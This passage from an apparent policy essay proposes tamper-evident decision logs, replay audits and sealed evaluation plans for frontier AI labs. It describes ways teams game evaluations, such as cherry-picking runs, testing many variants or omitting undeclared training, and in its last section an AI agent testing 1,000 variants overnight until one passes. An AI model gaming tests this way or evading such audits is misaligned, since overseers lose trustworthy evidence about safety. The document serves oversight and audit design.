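In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a process that could provide better evidence. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. The first review would cover some models that the public never sees. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. Like a decision record, a safety case ties a conclusion to evidence.

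If OpenAI published how many models its reviews had delayed or sent back, outsiders could begin to judge whether the process affects decisions. But if the reviews had never stopped a model, that might be because teams had prepared more carefully or because the reviewers approved everything. The timing of the safety case would matter too, because a team that writes it after the company has settled on a release date has an incentive to justify the release.

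Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outsiders to see more of this work as it happens. In September he committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Martino Lena points out that days earlier, Anthropic had released its model Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK AI Security Institute early access. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would put evaluators inside all frontier labs.

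An evaluator based at the lab could see the four bad test runs as well as the good one, and could ask why a test continued after an alert. How much this would achieve depends on who sets the terms. At OpenAI, METR's investigators saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but had agreed not to examine how the company handled the incident. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the labs. Such a team would presumably answer to a regulator, giving the lab less say over which questions it could ask.

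## A decision log for training runs, evaluations and releases

An evaluator who works inside a lab still depends on what the staff write down. If nobody records why a test continued or who objected to a release, the evaluator must rely on people's memories. In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues proposed a detailed design for such a record, in the form of an audit trail.

### Approvals, waivers and attestations

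Many AI developers use software that saves the settings, data and scores of each training run, but it usually doesn't save who approved a change or why. Ojewale and colleagues put both kinds of information in one log. Programs write the technical entries, for instance when a training run starts, an evaluation finishes or a new version goes live. People write the decision entries, which come in three types. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or the release of a model. A risk waiver permits an exception to the normal rules for a limited time or purpose. An attestation states that something is true, for example that the evaluations were complete.

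Each decision entry records the person responsible, their reason, any conditions and the supporting documents. All entries use the same identifiers for models, datasets and releases, so an auditor can find every entry about one model and check, for example, whether it was approved before it was released. The log can also record who has read it.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version. A developer adds a few lines to a training script, which then writes its own log entries. Managers type approvals and waivers into a program that prompts them for the owner, reason and scope. All entries go into one file as a hash chain, and another program checks the file by recomputing the hashes.

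The prototype shows that a log like this is easy to build, but nobody has tried it on a team with something to hide. If a developer leaves those few lines out of a script, the run isn't logged. The checking program reads only the file, so it can't detect whether someone has deleted the last entries, a limit it shares with the one in *PerceptFence*. Ojewale and colleagues suggest outside timestamps for stronger versions. They also concede that a log shows the order of events, not what caused them, and that a system in constant use could generate millions of entries.

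### One release in eleven entries

Suppose the evaluation team that got one passing score in five runs now works at a lab with such a log. The names and hashes are invented.

| Entry | Date | Type | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 May | Approval | Training run 12 may start. It ends at step 50,000. Staff pause it if the hacking test passes 40. Owner: head of training. |
| 2 | 22 May | Training | Run 12 ended at step 50,000. Highest hacking score: 33. Hash of the final model: 5c1e. |
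| 3 | 25 May | Commitment | Hash of the plan for the refusal test: 9d07. |
| 4–8 | 26–28 May | Evaluation | Refusal test on model 5c1e, runs 1 to 5. Scores: 71, 74, 69, 78, 72. |
| 9 | 29 May | Opening | Text of plan 9d07: five runs, and the average must reach 75. |
| 10 | 2 June | Risk waiver | The average, 72.8, is too low. A release to 1,000 testers may go ahead for 30 days, because a filter blocks 90 percent of the requests that the model wrongly answered. Owner: head of safety. |
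| 11 | 3 June | Approval | Release model 5c1e to 1,000 testers. Three reviewers for, one against: nobody has tried the filter in languages other than English. Forecast: at most two serious incidents in 30 days. |

The lab releases the model anyway, but a reader can now see that it failed its test, who made the exception and what one reviewer was worried about.

### When training stops

Entry 1 would expose two kinds of corner-cutting. Without a fixed stopping point, the team could test the model every thousand steps and stop wherever the refusal score happened to be highest. It could also keep training after the hacking score passed 40, then say the limit had only been a guideline.

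The team could respond by calling its first few attempts experiments and logging only the one that went well. It could also write a vague rule, such as "stop when performance is satisfactory", or write a good rule and log a false account of the run. An outsider can detect a false account only by checking the training itself.

Each step of training uses a batch of data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a way for a developer to prove that it had done this work, using saved copies of the weights called checkpoints. A checker can rerun the training from one checkpoint and see whether it leads to the next. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, extended the idea to government inspections. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, labs would keep enough information to prove how each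 snapshot arose, and governments would track the chips.

Rerunning everything would take as much computing as the original training, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for checks that need less. They found that a model does unusually well on data it was just trained on, so a checkpoint should do best on the data that the lab says it used immediately before. Their checks caught all the published attacks on earlier schemes and used as little as 1.3 percent of the original computing. But they tested the method only on small models, could not prove that it would withstand new attacks, and said it would almost certainly miss a change to only a few data points. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed both scale and resistance to cheating as unsolved.

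Rounding is another obstacle. Different chips add numbers in different orders, which changes how the results are rounded, so an honest rerun can give slightly different weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, fixes the order of every operation so that anyone can replay any step on ordinary hardware and get an identical result. Its model has about a billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

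*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) combines exact replay with sealing. The company doing the training seals a record of every step before the auditor picks random steps to rerun. In a run of 200 steps, ten random checks have a 5 percent chance of including a false step if only one step is false, and a 41 percent chance of including at least one if ten are. The auditor can improve these odds by concentrating on steps with unusual reported figures. For the same chance of detection, this cut audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests where the cheat was a changed training setting. In another test, where the cheat was skipping steps and the reported figures looked normal, it took 38 percent longer than purely random checks.

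A lab would still pass such an audit if it trained on harmful data and recorded it faithfully, or if it sealed run 12 and left out runs 1 to 11. To find undeclared runs, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an inspector hash and timestamp all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The lab would later have to show that its declared work accounts for all of that data. This method wouldn't detect runs in a data centre the inspector doesn't know about.

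These methods matter most where the parties expect each other to cheat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include cryptographic proofs of training, and three include rerunning declared work. For an ordinary company log, checkpoint hashes and a stopping rule written in advance are probably enough to start with, as long as the lab keeps the checkpoints so that someone can rerun part of the training later.

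### Questions the lab hasn't seen

Entry 3 fixes the scoring rule before the first official run, so the team can't decide on Friday to count only the best run. But the team could have run the test informally in mid-May and written the plan already knowing that the model would pass. It could also have chosen an easy test, or trained the model on similar questions.

Outsiders can prevent most of this by choosing the questions after the lab has fixed the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this. The lab first publishes a commitment to the weights. The auditor then picks the questions, and the lab returns the score with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the score is right without revealing the weights. For the operations measured, making the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

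It is fast because it proves only the test result, not the training. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 50,000 steps of run 12 would take about 17 months, and a step of a large language model takes far more computation. An auditor who is allowed to see the model can skip the cryptography and run their own private set of questions at the lab.

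### The best of 27 variants

The software logs every run at launch, so entries 4 to 8 stop the team from filing only the 78. But the team could train 27 slightly different variants, test each one once and submit the best, and the log would show only one run for that model.

Suppose that all 27 are equally good and that their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. The chance that one variant scores less than x standard deviations above the average is Φ(x), so the chance that all 27 do is Φ(x)²⁷. At x = 1.95 this is 0.974²⁷, or about one half. The expected value of the best score is

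E = ∫ x · 27 · Φ(x)²⁶ · φ(x) dx ≈ 2.0

where φ is the bell curve itself. The best variant will on average score two standard deviations above the rest without being any better.

| Equally good variants | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The team's five scores have a standard deviation of about 3.4. If all 27 variants have a true score of 72.8, the highest measured score will be almost 80 on average, above the pass mark of 75.

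The number 27 comes from a real case on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Companies could test as many variants as the site had room for, and the site published scores only for models they released. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

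"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured the effect of entering a model more than once by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can test many variants and keep the best one benefits from this noise.

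The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the scores would vary. The arithmetic supports this objection, because gaining 100 points from ten variants implies a standard deviation in scores of about 65 points, while gaining 50 points from 20 variants implies about 27.

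Arena estimates that the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes. That implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the best of 27 would gain about 10. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the gain would be about 17 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place in the ranking. This is much less than 100 points, but enough to overtake a few close rivals.

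Variants also differ in real ways, and *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note giving Arena's side of the argument, treats this as a separate matter. If one variant is better, one purpose of a ranking is to help the company find it. But the variant voters like best may not be the best model for other purposes. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta had customised the Llama 4 version in its ranking to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). A lab that picked the best of 27 variants on a refusal test could likewise end up with the one best suited to that test's questions.

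Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time, but Arena has done neither. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let companies test several variants anonymously, withdraw them and see the results privately. If a company then releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. A company that wants a score listed at launch must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena has kept a dated public list of changes to its own scoring method since July 2025, but it doesn't publish how many variants each company tried.

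The new votes are a good way to correct for noise, because they weren't used to choose the variant. A lab can do the same by testing its chosen model once more on new questions and using only that score. The log should also count how many times the lab ran each test across all variants, including those it later dropped. The simplest way to do this is to keep the questions on a server that logs every request for them, whichever model is being tested.

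### Exceptions with an end date

Without entry 10, someone might have rounded 72.8 up to "about 75". The waiver makes the exception visible and gives it an end date, so a program can raise an alarm if the testers still have the model on day 31. Readers can also check part of its stated reason, that the filter blocks 90 percent of the bad requests.

A lab in the habit of granting waivers could renew this one every month, or it could lower the pass mark to 70 in the next plan and need no waiver. Readers should look at how often the lab renews waivers and changes its pass marks, as well as at its reasons. The waiver form has to be short, because an evaluation team facing a ten-page form might find a way to make the score pass instead. At Deloitte Canada, some auditors changed their computer clocks partly to avoid writing a note.

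### Objections and the released model

Entry 11 would make it hard for the lab to claim after an accident that nobody had foreseen the problem. The obvious way to avoid such an entry is for the head of safety to talk to the doubtful reviewer in private before the vote, so that the log shows four votes in favour.

The lab could reduce this pressure by having each reviewer write down a view and seal it before the discussion starts, then opening all four together. Unlike the newer members at the Federal Reserve, the reviewers would commit to a view before hearing what the most senior person wanted. Nobody seems to have tested this on release decisions, and a manager could still pressure the reviewers before they write their views.

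Users must also get the model that the reviewers approved, and model signing helps with this. The lab signs the hash of the weights, here 5c1e, so that users can check a downloaded model as they would a software package. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), the training platform, rather than the developer, produces a signed list with hashes of the data and the model. The prototype handles only simple tasks with tables and images. If the lab keeps the weights private and offers the model only over the internet, users have nothing to hash, so an auditor with inside access has to confirm the match.

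### Who holds the log and who reads it

The lab should keep the full text and send the latest hash to at least two outside organisations every day. This costs almost nothing, reveals no secrets and limits undetected backdating to about a day. The lab could also send the number of entries of each type, so that outsiders know how many waivers it granted. The person who controls the signing key shouldn't be on the team that writes the entries. *NovaFabric* acknowledges that whoever holds the key can sign a false record that no later check will catch.

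Paying people to read a decision log costs much more than storing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of outside audit. Its cost figures are loose estimates, and its dates for the top two levels depend on investment starting soon.

| Level | What the auditors get | What they can catch | Cost | Feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks with one system, relying heavily on the lab's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policy and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
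| 2, moderate | Months of access, with decision records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Cherry-picked test results, careless practice | About $1 million or more | During 2026 |
| 3, high | Several years of access to everything, including records of computing use | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, with tamper-evident logs across all systems | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

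The team's trick with five runs falls under level 2, where auditors repeat some of the lab's evaluations and read its decision records. Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident logging of all systems for level 4, but a sealed decision log is much simpler, so a lab could have one at level 2. Auditors would then know that nobody had altered the records before the audit.

An outside audit may come months after a release, so the lab also needs someone to read the log before the release who doesn't report to the people who want to ship. This reader can check every approval, waiver and objection, since there won't be many of them, but evaluation runs could number in the thousands and may have to be sampled. If 50 of 5,000 runs are irregular, a random sample of 100 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them. As in ReplayAudit, the reader should draw the sample only after the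 lab has sealed the entries.

### What triggers an entry

A log that depends on people remembering to add entries will miss the ones they would rather not make. Ojewale and colleagues suggest requiring an approval entry before any release. If a lab builds this rule into its release software, the software will block any model that lacks the entry. Browsers enforce the logging of website certificates in the same way. The rule only works if no older release method stays open, as one did at axios.

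Researchers also need to try things without justifying each one. For exploratory runs, software could record only the model, the test, the time and the person, without requiring a reason or approval. Exploratory scores wouldn't count against the team or in favor of a release. To support a release, the team would need a new run under a sealed plan, on questions that the exploratory runs hadn't used. Researchers treat a pilot study the same way when they decide in advance that it is a pilot.

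This arrangement requires a second set of good questions, which can be expensive in specialised fields such as biology. It also reveals the number of exploratory runs, which a manager could misuse to judge how hard people work. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs as an excuse to watch employees. The lab could show managers only the totals for each project and let only auditors see the names.

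### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Outsiders don't need to see most of the log's text. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company publish a signed reference to an entry and a few harmless details, such as the model's version and hash. Auditors who need the rest can read it under a confidentiality agreement, at the lab or on a computer the lab monitors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Companies considering a merger already use similar arrangements to examine each other's secrets.

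Legal exposure is harder to solve. An objection like the one in entry 11 could be used as evidence against the lab, which gives staff a reason to raise their doubts aloud instead of writing them down. A law could keep such objections out of court, but it would also remove one of the reasons to take them seriously. A better approach is to make a missing record worse for the lab than an awkward one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a lab refuses access without a good reason. The same rule could apply to a release with no recorded discussion. Reviewers could still write bland entries, but those would protect the lab less than an entry showing that it had considered the problem and acted on it.

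The lab should also decide in advance how long it will keep the log. Deleting old entries on a published schedule looks less suspicious than deleting them after an accident, and it leaves an opponent fewer records to search. The period has to be long enough for slow harms to appear. US audit firms keep their files for seven years, which seems a reasonable starting point.

### Decisions made by AI agents

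Counting runs matters even more when AI agents do the work, because they can run evaluations and change training code much faster than people can. An agent could train and test 1,000 variants overnight. In the refusal example, the best of 1,000 equally good variants would be expected to score nearly 84. No person would have chosen to cheat, and the agent might only have had instructions to find a version that passes.

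Existing rules give little guidance on logging agents' actions. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act does not specify a log of an agent's working session. The paper also quotes an OWASP security standard that calls for logs of important actions to include who approved them, when, with what settings and with what result. A decision log could sensibly also name the person who gave the agent its task and list the limits they set. An agent's action should trigger an entry whenever the same action by an employee would.

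Even if the agent can't access the recording software, the record may have gaps. In NovaFabric's tests, the system captured every expected call to a model or outside tool, but only about 65 percent of the evidence the researchers had listed for their ten scenarios. It also doesn't capture the model's internal reasoning, so the log can include the reason an agent gave but can't show whether that reason led to the action.

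Approvals and waivers should still come from a named person, since an agent has no career or licence to lose. But if the agent sends 300 requests in an hour, the person has 12 seconds for each and will probably approve them all. Anyone reading the log can spot this if it records when each request arrived and when the person answered. The lab could then let the agent handle routine choices within fixed limits and reserve human approval for a few decisions, such as changing a pass mark, ending a training run early or releasing a model.
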